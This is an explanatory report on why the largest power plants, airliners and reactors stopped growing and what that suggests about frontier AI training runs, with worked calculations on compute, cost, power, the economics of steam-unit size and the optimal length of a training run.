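# Technologies whose largest systems stopped growing as costs fell, and what they suggest about frontier AI training

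## What it means for the largest system to stop growing

For most of their history, power plants, airliners and electric lamps grew as they became cheaper to build or run. Engineers put part of each improvement into a larger turbine, a faster aircraft or a brighter room. The growth ended at different dates, apparently for different reasons, although engineers kept improving the technology. The largest AI training runs are still growing, and have grown several-fold a year since 2020. Training a model means adjusting billions of internal numbers over weeks or months of calculation on many thousands of chips. When do falling costs stop making the largest systems larger, and would the reasons that turbines and aircraft stopped growing also apply to training runs?

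### Flagships, units and footprints

A technology's flagship is its largest or highest-performing single system in service at a given time. The Airbus A380 has been the flagship airliner by size since 2007. In AI, the flagship is the training run that uses the most compute, measured as the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) in a model's final training run. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks training compute, listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Elon Musk's company xAI released the model in July 2025.

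Service is what the user gets from a system, such as light from a lamp, speed from an aircraft or computation from a cluster of chips. Footprint is what the system takes up to provide that service, mainly electric power, chips and land. The two can grow at very different rates. Epoch AI estimates that training drew 4.8 megawatts (MW) for GPT-3 in 2020, 19 MW for GPT-4 in 2023 and 110 MW for Grok 3 in 2025. From GPT-3 to Grok 3, power grew 23-fold while compute grew about 1,100-fold.

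A unit is one machine, and a site holds several. *Meta-analysis of unit and industry level scaling dynamics in energy technologies* (Wilson, 2009) illustrates the difference with wind power. Over thirty years, the largest turbines grew from kilowatts to 3–5 MW, while wind farms grew from a few megawatts to several hundred. The scale frontier is the largest unit size reached by each date, and a ceiling is a level where the frontier stays for a long period.

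For AI, the unit is the cluster that carries out one training run, and the site is the data-centre campus. The largest known campus, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard of growth rates updated in November 2026. The largest campus does not necessarily host the largest training run, since its owner can use it for many smaller jobs or for users' queries. A run can also span several campuses, and Epoch AI points out that Google DeepMind has already trained models this way. Wilson concedes that the choice of unit is "somewhat arbitrary" for complex systems such as computing, where the unit could be the semiconductor, the chip or the whole computer.

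An efficiency gain means getting more service from the same money or the same energy. A heat pump that gives the same warmth for a third of the electricity is more energy-efficient, but whether it also gives more warmth per dollar depends on the price of the pump.

Rebound is the part of an efficiency saving that greater use cancels. Suppose a driver replaces a car that burns 10 litres of fuel per 100 km with one that burns 8. If she drives the same distance as before, her fuel use falls by 20 percent. If cheaper driving leads her to drive 10 percent further, it falls by only 12 percent. The extra driving has cancelled 8 of the 20 percentage points, so the rebound is 40 percent. If she instead drives 50 percent further, she burns 20 percent more fuel than she did with the old car, a rebound of 200 percent. A rebound above 100 percent is called backfire.

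The growth in power used for AI training looks like backfire, but growth figures alone do not show how much of it efficiency gains caused. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the energy efficiency of AI hardware has improved by roughly 40 percent a year, while the power required to train frontier models (the most advanced of their time) has doubled annually. Rebound covers only the extra use that the efficiency gain itself causes, and developers would probably have built larger clusters even with less efficient chips.

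### Why cheaper compute usually enlarges the frontier

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why falling costs tend to push the frontier outward rather than reduce the resources used. In the paper's model, an investment of *i* dollars buys a compute budget *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), where *f*ₕ is the price performance of the hardware. That budget yields an AI model with performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), where *f*ₐ is algorithmic efficiency, the performance that a given number of operations can produce, so *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Both functions rise over time, as chips get cheaper and researchers find better methods.

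A fixed level of performance costs less each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. For example, training a classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A fixed investment also buys more performance each year, which they call the performance effect. As a result, newcomers reach the old frontier just as the leaders move beyond it.

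Prices for using finished models fit this pattern. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) find in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen about five- to tenfold a year, but much of the progress on advanced benchmarks came only with models that cost more to run. These figures cover running models, not training them, so they are more relevant to demand for better models than to the cost of making one.

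The argument so far does not explain why the largest system would grow in dollars or megawatts. Pilz and colleagues first hold each actor's investment constant, and a leader with a constant budget still moves ahead. They then add rising budgets as an observed fact. AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest investors, which widened the gap between them and everyone else. The model therefore explains what a leader gets for its money, but not why it keeps spending more. Most of the historical precedents concern that second question.

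Pilz and colleagues do describe a condition, which they call a performance ceiling, under which the leader gains little from further efficiency. The ceiling is technical when a model has extracted everything relevant from its training data, though the research they cite found this only in a simplified experiment. It is practical when performance still improves but users no longer benefit. For example, better accuracy on rare words does not help a voice-controlled device that needs to recognise a fixed set of commands. Once leaders reach either kind of ceiling, the access effect continues and smaller actors catch up.

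How much this matters for a general-purpose model is uncertain. Classifiers passed 99 percent accuracy on handwritten digits in the early 2000s, and the thirtyfold rise in investment came later, because developers had moved on to harder tasks. Competition can also keep leaders spending when performance is near a ceiling. In algorithmic trading, a small improvement in speed can repay a large outlay because a marginal advantage is enough to beat a rival. Some abilities also appear abruptly with a modest increase in compute, which gives a leader a reason to try a larger model even when recent increases have disappointed.

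### The accounting of a training run

Two identities tie service, spending and footprint together:

training compute = spending × compute per dollar

power = operations per second ÷ operations per joule

A watt is one joule per second, so a cluster's power in watts is its speed in operations per second divided by the number of operations it performs per joule.

Two training runs show how the spending identity works. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and $40 million, and Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP and $500 million. Both costs are in 2023 dollars and count only the share of the cluster's cost that falls within the training period. A dollar bought about 5 × 10^17 operations for GPT-4 and 10^18 for Grok 4. Compute grew 24-fold in a little over two years because spending rose by a factor of 12.5 and the compute bought per dollar rose by a factor of 1.9.

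Growth rates multiply in the same way. Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard puts annual growth at 5x for the training compute of frontier language models, 3.5x for training costs and 1.49x for AI chip performance per dollar. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the 5x growth in compute. Measured in logarithms, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in compute, and better chip performance per dollar accounts for the rest.

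The agreement is partly luck. Epoch AI's compute series begins in 2020 and its chip series in 2023, and it gives no period for its cost figure. Its estimate of compute growth ranges from 4x to 6x. Its older cost series grows by only 2.4x a year, the same rate that Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) found for the most compute-intensive models since 2016, and 2.4 × 1.49 is 3.6, well short of 5. Even trends from a single dataset can disagree. When Epoch AI split compute growth into more chips (1.69x a year), longer runs (1.53x) and faster chips (1.41x), the product was about 3.6, against 4.17 for compute measured directly, because different models lacked different data. The identity, which is exact for a single run, is therefore only approximate for trends.

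The chip figure is also narrower than "compute per dollar" suggests. Epoch AI calculates it from the purchase price, in constant 2025 dollars, and the specification-sheet speed of the accelerator cards sold each quarter. It leaves out servers, networking and electricity, and real workloads run below the specified speed. The 90 percent confidence interval is 36 to 66 percent a year. By this measure, compute per dollar rose about 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

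A run the size of Grok 3 illustrates the power identity. If its 3.5 × 10^26 operations took 100 days, the cluster would have to perform about 4 × 10^19 operations per second. An H100 performs up to 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), so the chips alone would draw at least 29 MW. The estimate for Grok 3 is 110 MW. The gap is partly because processors account for only about 40 percent of the power that AI data centres use, and partly because chips run below their peak. The assumed 100 days may also be wrong.

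The power a training run needs also depends on its length, since spreading the same operations over twice the time halves the power. Epoch AI finds that frontier language-model runs have lengthened by about 1.4x a year since 2020. If compute grows 4.5x a year, and efficiency and run length each grow 1.4x, power should grow 2.3x, close to the historical rate of 2.2x.

### Three meanings of "stopped"

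A technology's largest system can stop growing in service, spending or footprint. A simple calculation shows how much the consequences differ. It assumes that run length stays constant, that the cost of a run follows chip prices, and that performance per dollar keeps improving by 1.49x a year and energy efficiency by 1.4x.

| What stays fixed | Compute, yearly change | Cost, yearly change | Power, yearly change |
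|---|---|---|---|
| Service (compute) | none | down 33% | down 29% |
| Spending | up 49% | none | up 6% |
| Footprint (power) | up 40% | down 6% | none |

If service stops growing, the largest training run uses the same compute each year and gets about a third cheaper annually. A $500 million run would cost roughly $335 million after one year and $68 million after five, so many more organisations could afford it. The resulting model could still improve because of better algorithms. Epoch AI estimates algorithmic progress at about 3x a year (range 2x to 6x), so a run would match one that used roughly three times as much compute a year earlier.

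If spending stays flat, compute still grows 1.49x a year. Over five years it would grow 7x, compared with about 3,000x at a rate of 5x a year. Developers used to the faster rate might well call this a standstill, and during a slow period like 2023 to mid-2024, compute would nearly stop growing. Power use would also stay almost flat, because compute per dollar and compute per watt improve at similar rates.

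The largest training systems can stop growing in footprint while developers still have plenty of money. Fattorini and colleagues estimate that energy makes up only 2–6 percent of the cost of developing a frontier model. A power shortage therefore may not show up in budgets beforehand. Developers could soften its effect for a time with longer training runs. If run length kept growing 1.4x a year, compute could double annually at constant power.

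All three meanings concern the single largest system, and an industry can keep expanding after that system stops growing. Airlines can carry more passengers by flying more aircraft of the same size. An AI company can likewise buy far more compute without a larger training run, by using the chips for experiments and for answering users. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to a November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. This increase is strong evidence of demand for compute but much weaker evidence about the size of the next flagship model.

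Outsiders may also struggle to tell whether growth has stopped. Growth of 5x a year from Grok 4 would have put the September 2026 flagship above 3 × 10^27 FLOP, more than six times the largest known run. It is more likely that the public record was incomplete than that the frontier paused. Pilz and colleagues had already observed that leading developers were reluctant to share even how much compute they used, and Epoch AI's September overview still named a data centre less than half the size of Colossus 2 as the world's largest.

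The historical record is clearer, at least about dates. The table below uses Wilson's dates for power plants, reactors and airliner size. These are the dates of the largest units in his data, which end in 2000 for power plants and reactors. For speed, the table uses Concorde, the supersonic airliner that entered service in 1976, and for lighting it uses the spread of LED lamps in the 2010s. The explanations are the usual ones, and some are open to dispute. One depends on economies of scale, the fall in cost per unit of output as a system gets bigger.

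| Precedent | Marker | What stopped | Mechanism usually blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-plant units | Zimmer coal unit, 1991 | Service and footprint of one unit | Economies of scale ran out |
| Airliner speed | Concorde, 1976 | Service (speed) | Passengers would not pay for the next step |
| Airliner size | Airbus A380, 2007 | Service and footprint of one aircraft | Smaller aircraft became competitive |
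| Household lighting | LED lamps, 2010s | Spending and footprint (electricity) | Demand grew more slowly than price fell |
| Reactor size | Ignalina, 1984 | Service and footprint of one unit | Regulation and accidents |

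## Power plants, where bigger units stopped being cheaper

Records of power plants go back more than a century, and the size of a single machine is easy to measure. In a steam unit, a boiler burns fuel to make steam, which spins a turbine that drives a generator. Each unit can run independently of the others at its station, so its capacity in megawatts shows how large a machine engineers were willing to build and utilities were willing to buy.

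### From 5 MW to 1,300 MW

The largest coal and gas units of 1910 had capacities of 5–10 MW, according to Wilson. Hirsh and Sovacool report in *Technological Systems and Momentum Change* that Samuel Insull's Chicago utility installed a 5 MW turbine in 1905, bought 12 MW machines in 1911 and was running a 208 MW unit by 1929. They report that other American utilities built larger units after the Great Depression, reaching 1,000 MW in 1965 and 1,300 MW in 1972. From 1910 to 1972, the capacity of the largest unit grew by 8–9 percent a year. Most new units were much smaller than the largest, and the average coal unit of the 1960s had a capacity of only 125 MW.

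Coal units almost stopped growing after 1972, and the early 1970s are a better date for their size ceiling than 1991, when the largest one in Wilson's data started up. That unit, the 1,400 MW Zimmer plant in Ohio, came 19 years after the first 1,300 MW unit and was only 8 percent larger. Its owners had designed it as a nuclear plant and switched to coal when they expected it to run $3 billion over budget, so its size may reflect the reactor plan more than the economics of coal.

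Later units have not changed the picture much.

| Fuel | Largest unit in Wilson's data | A recent large unit |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Zimmer, United States: 1,400 MW (1991) | Pingshan, China: 1,350 MW (2022) |
| Natural gas | Kostroma, Soviet Union: 1,200 MW (1980) | Anji, China: about 843 MW (2025) |
| Nuclear | Ignalina, Lithuania: 1,500 MW (1984) | Taishan, China: about 1,660 MW (2018) |

The Pingshan figure comes from Power Magazine's *China's Pingshan Phase II Sets New Bar*. Seetao's *The world's largest single-unit capacity coal-fired unit is connected* (2020) gives Pingshan the world record, which conflicts with Wilson's figure for Zimmer. One figure may be gross capacity, which includes the power a plant uses itself, and the other net capacity, which excludes it. The Anji figure is half of the 1,686 MW that GMT8 Press' *The largest stand-alone gas-fired power plant in our country*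 (2026) gives for the plant's two units.

The records also depend on what counts as a unit. Pingshan has one boiler but two turbine-generator sets, and Ignalina's reactors each fed two turbines. If single turbines are counted instead, the largest size has grown even less than the table suggests. Only nuclear units have clearly passed their old record, by about a tenth in 34 years.

### Why larger units had been cheaper

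Larger plants should cost less per kilowatt mainly because of geometry. The cost of a boiler or a pipe depends mostly on the material in its walls, which grows with its surface area, while its output depends on its volume. Surface area grows as volume to the power of two thirds, so *Scaling and Learning in Nuclear Energy* (Spinrad, 1980) gives the rule of thumb that capital cost should grow as capacity to the power of two thirds. Cost per kilowatt should then fall as capacity to the power of minus one third, and a plant twice as large would cost about 1.6 times as much.

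Real power plants save less than that. *Theory and Evidence for Using the Economy-of-Scale Law in Power Plant Economics* (Phung, 1987) reviewed earlier studies for Oak Ridge National Laboratory and found that most engineering estimates for coal plants of 400–1,000 MW had exponents of 0.7 to 0.9. At those values, doubling capacity reduces the cost per kilowatt by 7 to 19 percent. The savings were larger for plants of 100–400 MW. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) also concludes that economies of scale appear to have lowered construction costs.

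Larger plants also needed fewer workers per megawatt. Gordon (1992), in *Forward into the Past*, estimated from American plant records that a 10 percent increase in capacity raised employment by 5.4 percent, holding constant the number of units and how heavily the plant ran.

Power plants saved fuel by using steam at higher temperatures and pressures, which lets a turbine convert more of the heat into work. Thomas Edison's 1882 station turned 2.5 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity. By the 1960s the best steam plants converted about 40 percent, and the average was about 33 percent. New steel alloys made hotter steam and larger components possible, and some of the metallurgy came from wartime work on aircraft and artillery.

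Gains in efficiency and size supported each other, because more efficient units needed more expensive equipment and building them larger offset part of that cost. Cheaper electricity then created a market for still larger units. Hirsh and Sovacool report that American households paid about 544 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1892 and 10 cents in 1970, both in 2004 dollars. Electricity consumption grew 7 percent a year between 1920 and 1973.

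### Steam that was too hot and units that were too often idle

Richard Hirsh, a historian of technology, calls what happened next "technological stasis". Average thermal efficiency stopped rising first, levelling off at about 33 percent in the late 1950s. Raising it further required expensive steels and hotter steam, which corroded the metal. According to Gordon, who takes much of the engineering history from Hirsh's 1989 book, the 100-degree Fahrenheit rise in steam temperature between the typical units of the 1950s and 1960s made corrosion fifty times more active. Repairs took units out of service, and their higher efficiency saved no money while they were idle.

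Larger units did little to revive efficiency, because thermal efficiency barely improves above about 250 MW. Manufacturers therefore relied on savings in construction and labour, but by the end of the 1960s downtime was eroding those too. Utilities found that units above 600 MW were out of service as much as five times longer than units of around 100 MW. A larger mass of metal takes longer to cool before a repair and to heat up afterwards, and the more complicated machines had more parts that could fail. In the largest turbines, a blade weighing 7 pounds had to withstand a centrifugal force of up to 33 tons, and some blades twisted or cracked.

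A change in how manufacturers worked made these problems worse. Before the Second World War, they usually built a larger machine, corrected its faults and only then moved to the next size. Under pressure from rapidly growing demand, they began designing the next size before they had experience with the last. Hirsh calls the older method "design by experience" and the newer one "design by extrapolation". As a result, utilities bought groups of large units before anyone knew what they would cost to maintain.

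The clearest retreat was from supercritical boilers, which operate above about 3,200 pounds per square inch, where water turns to steam without boiling. They made up 63 percent of new installations in 1970–74 and only 6 percent in 1981–82. Utilities could still build them but had found that the fuel savings did not cover the cost of repairs.

### What Gordon's plant records and interviews add

The economist Gordon was trying to explain why American productivity growth had slowed. He assembled annual records for 401 fossil-fuel steam plants from 1948 to 1987, about 7,700 observations, and estimated how employment and fuel use depended on a plant's capacity, age, utilisation and other features.

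Output per employee grew by 7.5 percent a year from 1948 to 1968 and then fell by 0.4 percent a year until 1987. New plants accounted for much of the reversal. Adjusted for capacity and utilisation, labour productivity improved by 30 percent between plants built in 1948 and those built in 1967, then declined by 32 percent by 1987. Fuel efficiency also rose and then fell, with new plants converting about 28 percent of their fuel's energy into electricity around 1950, 35 percent in the mid-1960s and 32 percent in the mid-1980s.

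To find out why, Gordon telephoned 24 managers of plants that employed far more or far fewer people than his equations predicted. Most thought economies of scale had run out, though they disagreed about the size at which this happened. The manager of La Cygne in Kansas put the best size at 600–650 MW, and the manager of Bull Run in Tennessee thought 1,000–1,100 MW was the practical maximum. The manager of Homer City in Pennsylvania complained that manufacturers had extrapolated from smaller units and persuaded buyers that the larger ones would need no extra maintenance. When his company ordered another unit in the 1970s, it specified thicker boiler tubes and slower gas flow, and chose a 650 MW unit with subcritical steam.

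The interviews have weaknesses. In the first round, in 1982, Gordon spoke only to managers of overstaffed plants, who had reason to blame their equipment. Gordon himself noted that managers with poor results tended to blame outside causes, while those with good results credited themselves and their staff. The interviews also overlap with Hirsh's history, which cites an early draft of them to explain why utilities gave up supercritical boilers. The plant statistics are more independent, and they show the reversal in the same years.

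In *Economies of Scale in U.S. Electric Power Generation* (1976), Laurits Christensen and William Greene estimated how a utility's average cost varied with its total output in 1955 and in 1970. In 1955 nearly all firms could still have lowered their average costs by growing. By 1970 most electricity came from firms that had reached the flat part of the cost curve. Phung describes the curve as falling steeply for small firms, staying level over a wide range and rising for the very largest. Because the curve is for companies, and a large company can own many small units, it does not identify the best size of turbine, but it does show that the cost advantage of size was weakening before the 1973 oil crisis.

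### A worked example of the best size

Outages can cancel the savings from building larger units. If capital cost per kilowatt scales as unit size to the power of −0.2, the middle of Phung's range for coal plants, a 1,300 MW unit costs about 14 percent less per kilowatt than a 600 MW unit, since (1,300/600)^−0.2 ≈ 0.86.

But a utility cares about capacity it can use. Availability is the share of the time a unit is able to run. If the 600 MW unit is available 85 percent of the time and the 1,300 MW unit 73 percent, the larger unit provides only 0.73/0.85 = 0.86 times as much usable capacity per installed kilowatt. The capital cost per available kilowatt is then the same for both.

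Actual availability fell by more than this. Paul Joskow and Nancy Rose, whose figures Gordon cites, found that American units of 100 MW were available 82.8 percent of the time between 1969 and 1980, and units of 900 MW only 62.6 percent. If availability *A* declines in a straight line between those two points, then for a unit of *S* megawatts it is

*A*(*S*) = 85.3 − 0.02525*S* percent.

With a cost exponent of −*s*, capital cost per available kilowatt is proportional to *S*^−*s* / *A*(*S*). Setting the derivative to zero gives a minimum at

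*S* = [*s* / (1 + *s*)] × (85.3 / 0.02525).

For *s* = 0.2, the cheapest size is about 560 MW. The next table repeats both calculations for the ends of Phung's range.

| Exponent for cost per kW | Saving per kW at 1,300 MW compared with 600 MW | Availability that cancels the saving, starting from 85% | Cheapest size if availability falls with size as in 1969–80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 7% | 79% | 310 MW |
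| −0.2 | 14% | 73% | 560 MW |
| −0.3 | 21% | 67% | 780 MW |

The middle result is close to the 600–650 MW that La Cygne's manager recommended, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the true optimum because it rests on two data points and includes only capital costs. Including labour savings would favour a larger unit, while including the cost of replacing lost output with power from older, less efficient plants would favour a smaller one. Large units were also newer on average and more often supercritical, so size was not the only reason they broke down.

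With an exponent of −0.2, capital cost per available kilowatt stays within 4 percent of its minimum from 300 to 900 MW, so a utility that chose the wrong size within that range lost very little. Because the difference was so small, financing, construction time or expected demand could easily decide which size to order.

Availability later improved, though. Forced outages of Westinghouse equipment after its first year of service fell from 9 percent for machines shipped in 1965–69 to 0.5 percent for those shipped in 1980–84. The Cumberland plant in Tennessee gradually modified its two 1,300 MW units, which let it reduce its staff. Gordon's estimates suggest that the labour savings from larger plants, which were smallest around 1968, had recovered by 1987. If a 1,300 MW unit became as reliable as a 600 MW unit, the full 14 percent saving would return. Outages can therefore explain why growth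 stopped around 1970, but not why it did not resume after engineers corrected the worst faults.

### Demand, interest rates, fuel prices and environmental rules

Slower demand growth is the main alternative to the engineering explanation. American electricity consumption grew 7 percent a year before 1973 and about 2.4 percent a year over the next three decades. At 7 percent growth, a utility with a peak demand of 10,000 MW needs 700 MW more each year, so a 1,300 MW unit covers less than two years of growth. At 2.4 percent, it needs 240 MW more each year, so the same unit covers more than five years of growth, and for much of that time the utility pays for capacity it cannot sell.

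Gordon noted that new plants built in 1947–50 had two units on average, and that six plants in his data started with three or four. Their owners evidently had enough demand for a single larger unit and would have bought one if manufacturers could have supplied it at a lower cost per megawatt. This is indirect evidence that technology, not market size, limited the size of units in the early post-war years.

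The timing of the reversal also suggests that technology, rather than weak demand, was the cause. New plants normally run more than old ones because they use less fuel. In 1966–68 new plants ran at 59 percent of capacity, compared with 57 percent for all plants. In 1969–71 new plants ran at only 48 percent, while the average for all plants was still 57 percent. Weak demand would have idled the older plants first, and the oil crisis, which did reduce demand, came two years later.

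Gordon's breakdown of the productivity slowdown leads to a similar conclusion. Between 1958–68 and 1968–87, annual productivity growth at coal plants fell by 5.9 percentage points. Design factors such as capacity and age would alone have lowered it by 8 points, while changes in utilisation had almost no net effect. The breakdown has limited precision because it leaves 3 points unexplained in the opposite direction. Utilisation mattered more in the 1970s alone, when it reduced growth by 1.9 points a year.

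Slow demand growth may have discouraged American utilities from trying again, but it cannot be the only reason that coal units have stayed near the size they reached in 1972, because China's have too, even though demand there is growing quickly. Mysteel's *China's Yangxi Power breaks ground on world's largest coal-fired power plant* (2026) lists official figures showing that the country's generating capacity has passed 4 billion kilowatts and that power consumption grew 6 percent in the year to April 2026, close to the American growth rate before 1973 but in a far larger system. China could easily use the output of a 2,000 MW coal unit, yet Chinese companies mostly build units of 660 MW and 1,000–1,240 MW, and Pingshan's 1,350 MW unit is exceptional.

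Financing also added to the cost of large plants. Phung found that engineers and economists disagreed about economies of scale largely because they counted different costs. Engineers estimated equipment and construction costs and found clear savings. Economists looked at what utilities had finally paid, including interest and the cost of meeting regulations, and most found little or no saving for coal plants. In the 1970s, construction took two to three times as long as planned, particularly for the larger plants, while inflation and interest rates were high.

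In an example adapted from Phung, an 800 MW plant costs $1,500 per kilowatt and a 1,200 MW plant costs $1,300, or 13 percent less per kilowatt. If slower construction and greater risk add $200 per kilowatt to the larger plant alone, the economy of scale disappears, even though the equipment is as cheap as before. Phung expected economies of scale to matter again once regulation and construction times settled down. Almost forty years later, economies of scale have still not led to larger coal units.

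Higher fuel prices could have either encouraged or discouraged larger units. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity* points out that expensive coal makes an efficient plant more attractive, so the price rises after 1973 should have encouraged utilities to buy supercritical units. Utilities were abandoning them instead, which suggests that the maintenance problems were serious. Higher fuel prices also raised the price of electricity, which slowed demand, and this effect was probably more important for unit size.

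Environmental rules came too late to have started these problems. Serious equipment faults appeared from the early 1960s, but utilities began responding to federal air-pollution law only after the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970. The rules did add costs later. At the La Cygne plant, a device for removing sulphur from the exhaust required 40–45 workers, about a quarter of the staff at the time. No manager Gordon interviewed attributed more than a quarter of a plant's workforce to pollution control, and he concluded that environmental law could explain at most a third of the rise in staffing at existing plants. Regulation played a larger part for nuclear units, and the United States also set a legal limit on reactor size.

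The causes therefore seem to have acted in sequence. By the late 1960s, engineering problems had made the largest units a poor investment. Slow demand, high interest rates and long construction times then discouraged American utilities from paying to solve those problems at still larger sizes. Each cause was somewhat temporary, but together they lasted long enough for the industry to find other ways to grow.

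### Bigger stations made of ordinary units

Power stations could keep growing because a utility could build a larger plant without larger machines. Labadie, a coal station in Missouri that opened in 1970, reaches 2,400 MW with four generators. In *Flexibility of scale in large conventional coal-fired power plants*, Schroeder, Wiggins and Wormhoudt (1981) proposed stations of 1,500–5,000 MW made up of units of 400–600 MW, instead of the usual 800–1,300 MW. They argued that many economies of scale come from the size of the station, so they remain when its units are small. Smaller units also let a utility add capacity in steps as demand develops.

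Yangxi, on the coast of southern China, has grown in this way. Global Energy Monitor's *Yangxi Zhujiang power station* records two units totalling 1,200 MW in 2009 and two more totalling 1,320 MW in 2013. In June 2026 the owner began main construction of units seven and eight, at 1,240 MW each, and expects them to make Yangxi the world's largest coal-fired station. Each is about twice the size of either of the first two units, but smaller than the largest American unit of 1972.

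Other companies repeat even smaller machines. Enerdata's *CHN Energy commissions first 660 MW unit of 2.6 GW coal-fired project* (2026) describes a station in the Gobi Desert with four identical 660 MW units. Nuclear operators do the same. The Taipingling site in southern China will eventually have six reactors of one design, according to World Nuclear News' *Second Taipingling unit begins supplying power*. Canada did this decades earlier at its Pickering station, which began with four 515 MW reactors in 1971–73. Pickering added four more of the same size in the 1980s, even though Canada had moved up to 740 MW reactors at its Bruce station.

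Building the same design repeatedly also lowers its cost. Spinrad contrasts the scaling law with the learning curve, under which the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage each time a manufacturer doubles the number it has built. If that percentage is 10, the eighth unit costs 27 percent less than the first, almost twice the saving from moving from 600 to 1,300 MW in the worked example. The 10 percent is only an illustration, and some of the experience would carry over to a larger design. But a manufacturer that keeps changing the size of its product loses part of what it has learned, and in the 1960s turbine makers were changing size before they had learned much.

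### Efficient plants that did not have to be large

Steam units stayed the same size while their efficiency started to improve again. Pingshan converts 49.4 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity, on a measure that gives somewhat higher figures than the one American utilities use. Its developer has designed a successor that should exceed 50 percent with a capacity of only 660 MW. A coal unit that entered service in Shandong in June 2026 uses steam at 631 °C and, according to GMT8 Press' *The steam temperature reaches 631 degrees Celsius* (2026), has the highest steam temperature and efficiency of any coal unit. Its capacity is 1,000 MW, the size that American utilities had reached in 1965. Better materials and designs overcame the barrier to hotter steam that had stopped engineers in the 1960s, and engineers used the improvement to save fuel instead of building larger units.

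Natural gas was a bigger break with the past. In a combustion turbine, hot gas from the burning fuel drives the blades directly, without a boiler. A combined-cycle plant also uses the exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine. Because the same fuel does work twice, the plant can be very efficient without being very large. Anji, which China Daily (2025) describes as China's largest and most efficient gas unit, is 64.1 percent efficient. It replaces what had been the largest coal plant in its province.

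Small plants also gained a legal advantage in the United States. The Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 encouraged cogeneration plants, which produce electricity and supply the leftover steam to a factory. These plants were often smaller than 100 MW, about a tenth the size of a large utility unit, but they used at least half of their fuel's energy. Hirsh and Sovacool add that small plants took less time to build and put less money at risk while prices were rising quickly. They also suited a market that needed only modest additions of capacity each year.

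About three quarters of new American generators in the 1970s had a capacity of at least 300 MW, but fewer than a tenth did in the 2000s (Lawder 2015, *Shrinking Generation*). Counting generators exaggerates the shift, because a small turbine counts as much as a large one, but the shift is just as clear at individual utilities. Ameren Missouri, which owns Labadie, completed its last steam plant in 1984. Since 2000 it has built more than seven gas-turbine stations with a combined capacity of 2,470 MW, roughly the capacity of Labadie's four units.

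The 1978 law and the spread of combined-cycle plants came after steam units had stopped growing, so they could not have caused the halt, but they did remove a reason to resume. A manufacturer that solved the problems of a 2,000 MW steam unit would have had to compete with gas plants that were cheaper to finance, quicker to build and more efficient at less than half the size. Gas units have since grown too, and the ones at Anji, at about 843 MW each, are already larger than most of the steam units that utilities ordered in the 1960s.

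## Engineering limits on a single training run

Developers enlarge a cluster of AI chips by adding more copies of the same chip, much as utilities enlarged power stations by adding ordinary steam units. No single part has to grow, so clusters avoid failures like the cracked turbine blades in the largest generators. But the chips in a training run depend on each other more than the generators in a power station do. In the usual method, each chip works through its share of the data, all the chips combine their results, and none can start the next step until the slowest has finished. The whole cluster therefore behaves like one machine during a run, and it may work badly above a certain size.

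### How long a run is worth continuing

A developer can get more compute out of the same chips by running them for longer, and frontier runs have lengthened by about 1.4x a year. But a run mostly uses the hardware and methods available at its start, which fall behind while it continues. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* treats the problem as one of choosing when to start.

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and wants the best model it can get by a deadline *T*. If it starts at time *s*, it has *T* − *s* years to train. If hardware and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate *g*, the efficiency of its tools is proportional to *e*^(*gs*). Effective compute, meaning the number of operations adjusted for the quality of the algorithms, is then proportional to

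(*T* − *s*)*e*^(*gs*).

The derivative with respect to *s* is *e*^(*gs*)[*g*(*T* − *s*) − 1], which equals zero when *T* − *s* = 1/*g*. The best run therefore lasts 1/*g* years, whatever the deadline or the budget.

Epoch AI later estimated that algorithms improve 3x a year and hardware per dollar improves 1.35x a year. Because the two factors multiply, their continuous rates add, giving *g* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40 a year. The best length for a training run is therefore 1/*g* ≈ 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. The table shows how this length changes with other inputs, including the 1.49x hardware figure from the November 2026 dashboard and the ends of Epoch AI's range for algorithms.

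| Algorithms, yearly gain | Hardware per dollar, yearly gain | *g* per year | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35x | 0.30 | 40 months |
| 2x | 1.35x | 0.99 | 12.1 months |
| 3x | 1.35x | 1.40 | 8.6 months |
| 3x | 1.49x | 1.50 | 8.0 months |
| 6x | 1.35x | 2.09 | 5.7 months |

Faster progress in algorithms and chips shortens the optimal training run, so a slowdown would give developers a reason to train for longer. With steam units, by contrast, better technology favoured larger machines.

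The optimum is also fairly flat, as it was for the size of a steam unit. A run half the optimal length delivers 82 percent of the maximum effective compute, and one 50 percent longer than optimal delivers 91 percent. A developer in a hurry therefore loses little by finishing early, and runs could stop lengthening well before eight months. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* observed in 2024 that runs rarely exceeded six months, because no developer wants to release a model that is already out of date.

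If training runs keep getting longer by 1.4x a year, frontier runs will reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, according to Epoch AI. The 90 percent interval is August 2025 to September 2029, so runs may already have stopped getting longer. The trend is based on only 38 models, and the limit could be anywhere from 6.1 to 14.2 months. The calculation also assumes smooth progress, but chips arrive in generations.

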